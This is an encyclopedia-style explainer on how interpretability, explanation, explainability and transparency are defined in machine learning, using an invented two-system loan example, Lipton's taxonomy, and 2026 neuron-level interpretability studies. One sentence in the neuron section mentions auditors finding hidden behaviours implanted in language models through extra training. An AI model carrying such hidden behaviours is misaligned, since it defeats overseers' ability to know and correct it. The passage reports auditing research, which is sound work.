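# Interpretability, explanation, explainability and transparency in machine learning: what the terms mean and how they are distinguished

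## The four terms and a worked example

Interpretability, explanation, explainability and transparency are terms for what a person can know about a computer system that makes predictions or decisions. They are used in machine-learning research, technical standards and court. Roughly, interpretability is how far a person can understand such a system. An explanation is an account of the system, or of one of its outputs, that somebody offers to a person, and explainability is the capacity to give explanations. Transparency means either an understanding of the mechanism inside the system or the disclosure of information about it, depending on the author. Few authors keep to exactly these senses, and some treat two of the terms as synonyms.

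### Models and black boxes

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function f that produces a prediction f(x) from an input x, given parameters θ. The input might be the figures on a loan application, and the prediction a risk of default. The parameters are numbers, and training (or "fitting") sets them from past data.

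This definition is not specific to machine learning. Newton's law of gravitation is also a model, with one constant that physicists had to measure. Gambhir and colleagues hold that learned models differ from such classical ones only in size, but that difference is enormous. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a network that sorts images into categories, has about 50 million learned parameters and uses about ten billion arithmetical operations to classify a single picture. A person could check any one of those operations and still have no idea why the network labelled the picture as it did.

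Complexity of this sort can make a model a black box, meaning a model whose working a person cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts a function as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. Deep neural networks tend to be too complicated. An example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Secrecy and complexity call for different remedies, because a company can end a model's secrecy by publishing it, but this does not help anyone follow ten billion operations.

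### Why people ask for more than accuracy

One can judge a model by its results alone, without looking inside it. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described a group of researchers, 2% of statisticians by his estimate, who did something close to this. They treated the process that links inputs to outcomes as complex and unknown, fitted decision trees or neural nets to the data, and judged these models by how well they predicted.

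Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, see no need for explanations where a bad result has no severe consequences, or where long practice has shown that a system works, as with machines that sort postal codes. But an applicant who is refused a loan learns nothing about their own case from an accuracy figure, which is an average over many cases. Saeed and Omlin cite the European Union's data protection regulation, which they read as entitling such an applicant to ask for the reasons.

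Accuracy also measures success at the task the developers specified, which may not be exactly the task they care about. Saeed and Omlin give the example of a system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores how likely patients are to keep to the treatment. Developers who can see what such a model relies on may notice the omission. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) add more everyday uses: understanding a model's behaviour helps designers choose between models and decide which inputs to give them, and helps users judge whether to act on a prediction.

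People who combine a prediction with their own knowledge need to know which factors it already includes. According to Rudin, the COMPAS score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to weigh that separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already reflects the seriousness of the crime will leave it out of the decision, even if the score is accurate on average.

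### From printed rules to explanations from outside

The demand for explanations dates back at least to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that drew conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections. Its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that the explanations began as a debugging aid, a command called RULE that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule the program was currently applying. At a weekly meeting, the team realized that showing the rule in English would give a physician at least a partial justification for the question on the screen. The first journal article on MYCIN, published in 1973, included examples of these explanations. The developers soon added commands named WHY and HOW, and by their own account were pursuing "system transparency".

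*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, then three facts it has already established about the organism and the rule that links them: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) for a particular family of bacteria. The physician can then ask HOW the program established any of the three facts. For one of them, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the earlier question.

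*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, reports how physicians ranked fifteen abilities that such a system might have. They ranked explaining its decisions to physicians first and never making an incorrect diagnosis fourteenth.

Printing the rules still had limits. One MYCIN rule treated living in California's San Joaquin Valley as a sign that an infection might be fungal. The program could print this rule but had no information about why living there mattered. By the late 1980s, critics spoke of the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that users want only a replay of a program's steps. Research then slowed as expert systems declined, and Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter".

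From the mid-2010s, deep neural networks spread into many kinds of work, and often their own developers could not tell how the networks reached their results. The old method of explanation did not work for them. MYCIN's explanations were easy to produce because the program consisted of rules that people had written and others could read, whereas a neural network consists of millions of numbers set by training.

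Much of the new research therefore produced post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model generated after training by a method that does not change the model. LIME, proposed by Ribeiro and colleagues, is one such method. It takes the input whose prediction is to be explained, makes many slightly altered copies of it, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those results, and the formula's weights indicate which parts of the input mattered most for this prediction. Since LIME needs only inputs and outputs, it works on any model.

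LIME's linear formula is a surrogate model (Gilpin and colleagues say "proxy model"), a simpler model fitted to imitate a black box and offered as an explanation of it. LIME's surrogate imitates the black box only near one input. Other surrogates imitate the whole model. DeepRED, for instance, turns a neural network into a decision tree that follows it closely, though the tree can grow very large. Some post-hoc explanations are not surrogates. A salience map, for example, marks the parts of an image that influenced the output, and one way to make it is to cover the image piece by piece and watch how the output changes.

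### Three definitions that do not fit together

The number of terms grew along with the methods. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 articles and tabulated more than thirty notions related to explainability, including intelligibility, scrutability, persuasiveness and "cognitive relief". The older terms also lacked settled meanings. Zachary Lipton complained in 2016 that "interpretability" was ill-defined. The common definition of interpretability as the ability to explain also risks being circular.

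Ten years later, the terms are still used inconsistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports inconsistent use of both terms and of transparency. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 out of 15 interviewees tied interpretability to understanding the model's internals, regardless of the particular output, and participants saw explainability as the broader term. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) instead uses interpretability for how a model made a decision and explainability for why.

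Differences of emphasis like these would do little harm, but some definitions are incompatible. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a model interpretable to the extent that somebody observing it can understand what caused its decision. Miller also writes, "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'," so in this usage a model cannot have one without the other.

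For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability concerns the ability to connect that understanding with existing knowledge in the relevant science. A physicist has to interpret a model before explaining it, so explainable models that nobody can interpret "do not exist", while models that people can interpret but not explain are fairly common. Gilpin and colleagues also require an explainable model to be interpretable, but they add that it must be complete, which includes being open to audit and able to give relevant answers to questions.

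In a third usage, which Rudin finds the most common in machine learning and objects to, an explanation is a separate model that replicates most of the behaviour of a black box. A black box can then have an explanation and still be as hard to interpret as before. People usually build the second model because the first is hard to interpret.

In the usage that Rudin criticises, the phrase "explainable but not interpretable" describes a whole branch of research. For Gambhir and colleagues it describes, in general, nothing, and for Miller it is a contradiction in terms. Part of the conflict is verbal. The physicists want an explanation to connect a model with knowledge of the physical world, while Rudin notes that in machine learning the word refers to how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. Agreeing on definitions would not settle the rest, because the authors also disagree about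 whether approximating a model from outside amounts to understanding it. That question is easier to examine with an example small enough to calculate.

### A lender with two systems

Imagine a lender that has two systems for deciding on loans. The lender, the systems and all the figures are invented.

System A computes a score from three facts about the applicant:

s = 3L + 2D − Y

L is the number of late payments in the past year, D the number of open loans, and Y the number of years in the current job. The three weights come from training on the lender's earlier loans. System A refuses the loan when s is 5 or more.

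One applicant has two late payments, one open loan and two years in the job. The score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 2 = 6, so System A refuses the application. With one fewer late payment, the score would be 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 − 2 = 3, and the applicant would get the loan. Anyone who has the formula can try other changes. Without the open loan, the score would be 4, which is low enough for approval, but one more year in the job would only lower it to 5, which is still too high.

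System B refuses the same applicant. It averages the risk estimates of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has made more than one late payment or has spent less than three years in the job. Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer leads to an estimate of risk. A person could easily follow any single tree, but following all 500 is impractical. If each tree took only ten questions to reach an estimate, a person would have to work through 5,000 answers for one application and then average the 500 estimates.

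Now suppose an analyst at the lender looks for a simple score that imitates System B and arrives at System A's formula. In a test on 100 past applicants, the formula gives the same decision as System B for 95. If the lender offers the formula to the applicant as the reason for System B's refusal, the formula serves as a surrogate model and the applicant receives a post-hoc explanation.

The applicant would see the same formula in both cases. In System A the formula is the whole model, so it fully shows how the system reached its decision, although, as with the San Joaquin Valley, it does not explain why a late payment should count for three points. In System B the formula only approximately describes the model. It was wrong for five of the 100 past applicants, and it does not show which new applicants it will be wrong for.

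For System A, the statement "with one fewer late payment, you would have got the loan" follows from the formula. For System B it is a guess, though quite a good one, and the lender could check it by running System B on the altered application. Even if System B then approved the loan, that would not show that it had counted late payments, open loans and years in the job the way the formula does.

A model can be a black box because it is secret or because it is too complex to follow. System A's formula fits on one line, but it is a black box to the applicant if the lender refuses to disclose it. System B remains a black box even if the lender publishes all 500 trees, because nobody can follow them together.

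The three definitions differ on whether giving the applicant the formula makes System B more interpretable. In the usage that Rudin criticises, System B now has an explanation but is no more interpretable than before. Gambhir and colleagues count the ability to approximate a model's workings as interpretability, so on their definition the formula may make System B interpretable to some degree, depending on whether matching 95 in 100 past decisions is close enough. On Miller's definition, the answer depends on whether the applicant now better understands what caused the refusal. The match on past decisions doesn't show this, because two systems can agree on nearly every applicant for different reasons.

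## Lipton: interpretability names several properties

Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that interpretability is not a single property. The question left open for System B, whether a formula that imitates it makes it more interpretable, assumes that it is. The essay began as a workshop paper and later appeared in the magazines *Queue* and *Communications of the ACM*. Lipton noticed that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either they agreed on a meaning that nobody had written down, or the word was ill-defined and their claims had a "quasi-scientific character". He compared the reasons researchers gave for wanting interpretability with the techniques they offered, and concluded that the word was ill-defined.

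### Why people want more than a score

Lipton infers that people ask for interpretability when a model's training objective differs from what matters in use. Someone who has seen a model's accuracy score and still wants an interpretation must care about something the score leaves out. For example, a company that automates hiring wants productive employees, but it also wants its decisions to be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to write ethics as a function that could be added to the training objective.

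Lipton identifies five goals behind the demand for interpretability: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fair decisions. Trust is no clearer a term than interpretability. If it means confidence that a model will predict well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretation adds nothing. It can also mean a willingness to hand decisions over to the model, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If the model fails only where people fail too, handing decisions over makes the results no worse. If it fails on cases that people find easy, a person should still supervise it.

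Researchers who want causality hope that the associations in a model, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, will suggest causes they can test. Informativeness matters when a person makes the final decision. Lipton compares this situation to that of a doctoral student who asks an advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, the student has an answer but can't combine it with anything they already know.

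Fairness is a reason to want interpretability, because an accuracy figure gives little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race. Lipton adds that if people are to contest automated decisions, explanations must make claims that someone could show to be false. "You had two late payments" is such a claim. If the lender recorded one of them by mistake, the applicant can point this out, and System A's decision changes.

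Transferability means that a model keeps working in conditions unlike those of its training data. Credit scores can fail to transfer because borrowers react to them. For example, a borrower can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit without changing their spending. Lipton's medical example comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015). In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a type of linear model, scored 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

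A less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home, without the intensive care that kept their risk low.

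The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting, perhaps a similar pattern for pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change its asthma weight by hand.

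Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients and a model that adds up 56 terms, 46 for single facts about the patient and ten for pairs of facts. A doctor can view each term as a graph or a heatmap. The model showed the asthma pattern again, and it also gave suspiciously low risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. In this case the readable model was no less accurate than random forests, which combine many decision trees as System B does. It scored 0.857, and random forests scored 0.846.

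### "How does the model work?"

Lipton sorts the properties and techniques that supposedly make models interpretable into two categories. Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?" and post-hoc explanation concerns "what else can the model tell me?" Post-hoc explanation is possible without transparency, since people explain their decisions although nobody can follow the workings of their brains. Lipton does not treat the division as absolute, because some post-hoc techniques are meant to establish what particular parameters do, which is a question about how the model works.

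Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to its training method. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can use the input and the parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. System A is simulatable because it needs only two multiplications, an addition, a subtraction and a comparison with 5.

Lipton uses decision trees to distinguish the size of a model from the work needed for a single prediction, and the difference matters for System B. A tree that asks ten questions on the way to any estimate can contain up to 1,023 different questions, so the 500 trees can contain more than half a million. A single application requires only 5,000 of them, which would take a clerk just under three hours at two seconds each. Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective but thinks that human limits keep the vagueness within a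 few orders of magnitude. Three hours for one loan is probably too long to be reasonable, and the clerk would still not understand the model as a whole.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. This property helped with the pneumonia models. Nobody can keep 56 graphs in mind at once, but a doctor looking at the asthma graph alone can see that something is wrong. System A is decomposable, because its inputs are familiar facts and each weight is a number of points per late payment, loan or year. System B comes close. Each question in each tree makes sense to a loan officer, and so does the estimate at the end of a branch, but the loan officer cannot tell from these parts how they combine.

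Lipton warns against accepting decomposability blindly, because the meaning of a part can depend on the rest of the model. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Similarly, System A subtracts one point for each year in the job, but if the lender added the applicant's age to the formula, retraining might shrink that weight or reverse its sign.

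Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee, and Lipton says "we do not understand" why their training procedures work well. System A has algorithmic transparency if the lender trained it with a standard linear method. The usual ways of training large collections of trees involve random choices, so a second run on the same loans would give System B a different set of 500 trees. In either case, the applicant learns nothing about the refusal. Algorithmic transparency is useful mainly to engineers who must retrain a model on new data without supervising each run.

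### "What else can the model tell me?"

Lipton describes four common kinds of post-hoc explanation: text, visualization, local explanation and explanation by example. All four are possible for both of the lender's systems, but they add much less to System A.

| Kind | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A sentence read off the formula: the two late payments added six points | A sentence from a separate program, which may not match what the trees did |
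| Visualization | A straight line that rises three points with each late payment | A curve of estimated risk against late payments, for applicants who are otherwise alike |
| Local explanation | The same three weights for every applicant | A simple formula fitted to System B's outputs for applicants close to this one |
| Example | Past applicants with the same three figures | Past applicants who reach the same final branches in most of the trees |

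The risk is clearest in text explanations. Lipton cites a system in which one model learned to play a game and another learned to produce explanations like those of human players. The explanations could sound plausible without describing why the first model moved as it did. The later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* also criticizes researchers for discussing the form and appeal of explanations, including visualizations, without a rigorous standard for whether one was correct.

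Local explanations have a narrower scope than they may appear to. Changing a single pixel of an image can greatly change its salience map. Lipton also questions the use of LIME, which fits a simple formula around one input, on neural networks. One can directly calculate how a neural network's output responds to a small change in the input, and it is unclear what LIME adds to this besides noise. The objection does not apply to System B, because the output of a decision tree changes in jumps. The calculation would return zero for most small changes in the input, so a method that tries larger changes is more useful.

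Lipton's list does not include surrogates of the whole model, such as the analyst's formula, but the formula is clearly post-hoc. Under Lipton's distinction, the answer to the question about System B is that the lender has added a post-hoc explanation without changing the system's transparency, since nobody can work through the 500 trees any faster than before.

### Linear models and deep networks

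Many researchers held that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. Lipton denies that this is true for every property on the list.

Suppose the lender rebuilds System A to make it more accurate and replaces the three facts with 5,000 engineered features. These are quantities that engineers calculate from the raw records, such as the logarithm of the average gap between late payments, divided by the number of open loans. The model is still linear:

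s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₀₀₀z₅₀₀₀

Each z is a feature and each w its weight. Training still leads to a solution that mathematicians can characterize, so the model keeps its algorithmic transparency. It is no longer simulatable, because one score takes 5,000 multiplications, about as much work as the 5,000 questions of System B. By contrast, a small neural network with three inputs and two layers of four neurons has only 32 connection weights, so a person with a calculator could work through it in a few minutes. The new System A is not decomposable either, because nobody has an intuition about the logarithm of that gap, let alone about what its weight of −0.03 means.

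Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, such as the payment records themselves, so their inputs at least mean something to a person. Lipton therefore sees a trade-off between decomposability and algorithmic transparency, because a linear model often needs features so heavily engineered to match a deep network's accuracy that it loses the first, while the deep network lacks the second. In Lipton's earlier work on medical data, linear models approached a neural network's performance only with such features. Deep networks even have the advantage for some post-hoc explanations, because what they learn internally helps to find similar cases. Lipton grants that linear models have the better record in studying the natural world but knows of no theoretical reason for it.

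Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tested the common belief with one fixed definition. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs fundamentally less work to answer questions about the decisions of models in that class. They asked three main questions about models with yes-or-no inputs. What is the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse the decision? What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the decision whatever the others are? If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the rest lead to approval?

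The two questions about smallest sets are easier to answer for linear models than for neural networks. To find the smallest change, a computer can rank a linear model's inputs by how far each would move the score, then change them in that order until the decision flips. Neural networks have no comparable shortcut, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved quickly). Linear models have no advantage on the counting question, because even for a linear score it is hard to calculate how many combinations pass the threshold. So even under a single definition, the belief holds for only two of the three questions.

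This measure also differs from every property on Lipton's list. A computer can quickly find the smallest change for the 5,000-feature version of System A, even though no person can follow the model. Barceló and colleagues claim only that their notion of interpretability can be compared with common beliefs about the subject, not that it is the right one.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, applied the same approach to models that combine the votes of several smaller ones. Finding the smallest change is easy for one decision tree or a few, but hard for a large collection, even if each tree is tiny. A lender who wanted to simplify a system like B would therefore do better to cut the number of trees than to trim each one. With linear models, combining just two already makes the questions hard. These results describe how the work grows in the worst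 case as the number of inputs rises. If System B used only three facts about each applicant, a computer could try all the realistic combinations.

### Decomposability and the neurons of 2026

Lipton's defence of deep networks relied on their inputs. Decomposability also requires that the calculations between input and output make sense, and for years the evidence on this was poor. Each neuron in a network combines many numbers into one, called its activation, which is strong when the neuron responds to something in the input. The AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In one image model, a single neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional models that re-express a network's activations in units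 that are easier to read.

Several results from 2026 favour analysing the neurons themselves. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that describing a language model's computations takes no more neurons than autoencoder units. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

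Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the change to better tools and newer network designs. Many seemingly mixed neurons grew from one idea to a neighbouring one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on the weakest activation counted and on what counts as a single job.

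Two other groups of experiments make the claim less dependent on such judgements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related model and gave them to a second model. Using only a neuron's description, the second model distinguished passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still had several unrelated roles.

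*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. One neuron responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" for both. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, though these neurons generally represented related concepts.

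On this evidence, deep language models are far more decomposable than researchers believed in 2016 or even in 2023, at least in the layers these studies examined. As in the pneumonia case, readable parts let researchers look for patterns they had not thought to test for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in language models given additional training.

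None of this makes the models simulatable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active for each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A person may be able to interpret almost any neuron in a large model and still be unable to work through one prediction. The claim that neural networks are interpretable is now much better supported for their parts than for the whole, which is the sort of difference Lipton's vocabulary was meant to express.

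### Whether the word keeps a common meaning

Lipton concludes that researchers should settle on a specific definition of interpretability before making claims about it. They can show directly that a model is transparent in some sense, but for a post-hoc explanation they should state an objective and show that the explanation achieves it. Lipton also cautions that post-hoc explanations can mislead, and that insisting on transparency may sacrifice accuracy that would benefit patients, for example. Rudin is stricter and does not count a black box as interpretable even when it comes with an explanation.

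"Interpretability" can be a meaningful word even though it names several separate properties. The word "performance" is useful for cars, although it covers acceleration, top speed and braking, and a car can do well on one and badly on another. The three kinds of transparency have something in common, since each lets a person understand how a model, a part of it or its training works. Post-hoc explanations fit less easily, because Lipton includes some that reveal nothing about the mechanism. They share with transparency only the needs they are meant to meet.

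Practitioners' usage roughly follows this distinction. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, ten of 15 interviewees tied interpretability to a model's internals, which is what Lipton calls transparency. But seven of the 15 also considered "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeable, and most wanted common definitions. Gambhir and colleagues give a definition before they make claims, as Lipton asks, and theirs also concerns a model's inner workings. They add conditions that Lipton doesn't list, such as whether the code is public and whether others could retrain the model.

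Some researchers still hope for a single definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes that a model is interpretable if its user, given the same inputs, arrives at the same results. An applicant who has System A's formula meets this condition. The condition resembles simulatability but doesn't require the user to follow the model's own steps, so a loan officer who had learned to predict every decision of System B would meet it too. The paper acknowledges that checking the condition directly is intractable. Fifty yes-or-no facts about an applicant, for example, allow more than a quadrillion combinations.

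The paper also quotes Murphy's opposing view that there will never be a universal mathematical definition of interpretability. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) argues in response that a definition can refer to a human user and still be mathematical, but acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on how to formalize several of the relevant properties, including simplicity. Until they do, a list like Lipton's is more practical than a single definition.

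### Whether researchers took the advice

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. While 77% of the papers proposed a new method, only 11% formally defined what the explanations were supposed to achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers and agreed with 22. The 11% probably understates how many authors followed Lipton, who asked for a specific definition but not necessarily a formal one. Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as an example of a method with a clear objective, which is to find the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. A counterfactual explanation might be, for example, "With one fewer late payment, you would have got the loan."

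Evidence that explanations achieve their purpose is also scarce. In the same set of papers, 56% claimed to test whether the explanations were faithful to the model, but only 11% included a study with users. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a much larger set of 18,254 papers and found 128 with human tests, or 0.7%. This figure is almost certainly too low, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained certain phrases about human testing. They estimate that even a tenfold error would raise it to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found user tests in one out of five.

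Lipton's advice allows for claims that don't need a test with people. A researcher can show that a formula has three terms without recruiting anyone. But a claim that an explanation helps doctors or borrowers does need such a test, because it is about people. Suh and colleagues found that many of the tests that did take place asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable.

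## Biran and Cotton, Miller, Doshi-Velez and Kim: interpretability as human understanding

Lipton asked researchers to say which property of a model they meant by "interpretability". In 2017, several other authors instead called a system interpretable if somebody could understand it, and were not much concerned with how that person came to understand it.

In *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, a survey for a workshop on explainable AI, Biran and Cotton (2017) call a system interpretable if its "operations can be understood by a human", and this can happen "either through introspection or through a produced explanation". Some authors who cite this definition leave out the two routes to understanding, but the philosophers Beisbart and Räz (2022) include them in *Philosophy of science at sea*.

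Introspection here presumably means looking at the system itself. System A allows this, because the applicant can read the formula and work out the score. Nobody can understand much about System B by looking at its 500 trees, so it can become interpretable only through a produced explanation, such as the analyst's formula. That formula would have to help a person understand System B's operations, but it describes a different calculation that usually gives the same result. The formula may be good enough if "operations" means the overall pattern of decisions, but not if it means what the trees do.

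Not all later authors accept both routes. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) follows Rudin and counts only what a person can understand "simply and only by considering the predictor in itself". By that definition, the analyst's formula does not affect System B's interpretability, however well it matches.

Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, also read Biran and Cotton as fairly strict. They say Biran and Cotton separate research on interpretable models from research on interpreting and justifying predictions, much as Lipton separates transparency from post-hoc explanation. On this reading, Biran and Cotton reserve "interpretability" for the understanding of internal operations, so a system can justify its output without being interpretable. The reading fits the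 full quotation if a produced explanation counts only when it gives somebody information about those operations, which a justification need not do.

### Explanation and justification

Miller adopts Biran and Cotton's definition, in which a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily aim to describe how the system reached it. Suppose the lender sends the refused applicant two letters. The first reads, "Your score was 6, and we refuse applications that score 5 or more."

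The second letter is an argument that refusing was prudent. Of every 100 past borrowers with a similar record, 30 failed to repay. The lender earns 100 euros when a borrower repays and loses 600 when one doesn't. On 100 loans to such borrowers, it would earn 70 × 100 = 7,000 euros and lose 30 × 600 = 18,000, a net loss of 11,000 euros.

The first letter is an explanation if System A made the decision, but it is false if System B did, because System B calculates no such score. The second letter is equally good however the decision was made, even if a clerk tossed a coin. An explanation can also be correct when the decision is bad. If the lender recorded a late payment by mistake, the first letter still correctly reports why System A refused the application, but the second letter's argument fails, because the applicant's real record is better than that of the borrowers it describes.

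Researchers on expert systems already knew a version of this distinction. Mueller and colleagues report that those systems could state their rules but could not justify their routines or architecture. MYCIN, for example, lacked a medical reason for its San Joaquin Valley rule, and such a reason would have been a justification. Those researchers wanted a justification of the system's design, whereas Biran and Cotton want one of its decision. Mueller and colleagues add that one can justify a system that no human can interpret, for instance by formally demonstrating that its choices are optimal.

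Authors disagree about which of the two letters the lender owes the applicant. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) argue that people will find algorithmic decisions acceptable only if they consider them justified. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise hold that to decide whether to contest a decision, people need more than "mechanistic" information about how a model processes its inputs.

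*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues the opposite. A "mere justification" shows that an act was permissible, but not how a powerful institution reached its decision or whether it had the authority to make it. People may need explanations most when a decision was not justified, because then no honest justification is available.

Zhou and Joachims (2023) consider a group that must account for decisions it makes using a model's predictions of reoffending. Because the group has reason to defend whatever it decided, they call its account a "justification" rather than a good-faith picture of the system. The lender has the same motive and could write the second letter without ever looking at System B.

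The legal literature uses the words in yet another way. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as part of a justification. A justification names the main factors behind a decision and shows why the decision was right and just. By that standard, the second letter is not yet a justification, because it omits the factors that led to the refusal. An applicant who wants to appeal can use the first letter to check the record for mistakes and the second to dispute the argument for the refusal, for example by questioning whether those 100 past borrowers had a similar record.

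In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) generated written justifications for users with no expertise in machine learning, drawing on knowledge of the subject rather than of the model. In an experiment, the justifications significantly improved users' ability to tell whether a prediction was accurate. This is good evidence that the justifications were useful, but users may have learned when to trust the model without learning how it works.

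### Doshi-Velez and Kim: incomplete problems

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) start from Merriam-Webster's definition of "interpret", which is to explain or to present in understandable terms. They define interpretability as the ability to do this for a human. They admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and defining either term by the other risks circularity. They plan to develop working definitions of both through experiments.

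Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability arises when the people who build a system cannot completely specify the problem they want it to solve. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is. Incompleteness introduces an error that nobody has measured, often because nobody knows how to state what is missing.

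The lender faces both. It does not know exactly what share of borrowers like the applicant will default, but it can estimate that share from past loans, with a margin of error. It also wants its decisions to be fair, but it cannot calculate a margin of error for fairness. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who also use loan approval as an example, write that a person's notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode fully. Even a developer who encodes protection for particular groups may overlook other biases.

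Their other examples include safety, where engineers cannot list every situation in which a system might fail, and science, where nobody can fully state what would count as knowledge. Sometimes the objective is only a stand-in for the real goal, the mismatch that Lipton saw behind the demand for interpretability. Sometimes two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, conflict, and people have to settle the trade-off case by case. In all these situations, an explanation lets a person see the effects of the gap and check the system's reasoning against criteria that nobody managed to write into it.

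The argument also shows why people can do without explanations from systems that have worked well for a long time. One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples is aircraft collision avoidance, where errors can be catastrophic, so severe consequences alone do not create a need for explanation. When people understand the problem completely enough, they can rely on a system without understanding its reasoning.

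### Three levels of evaluation

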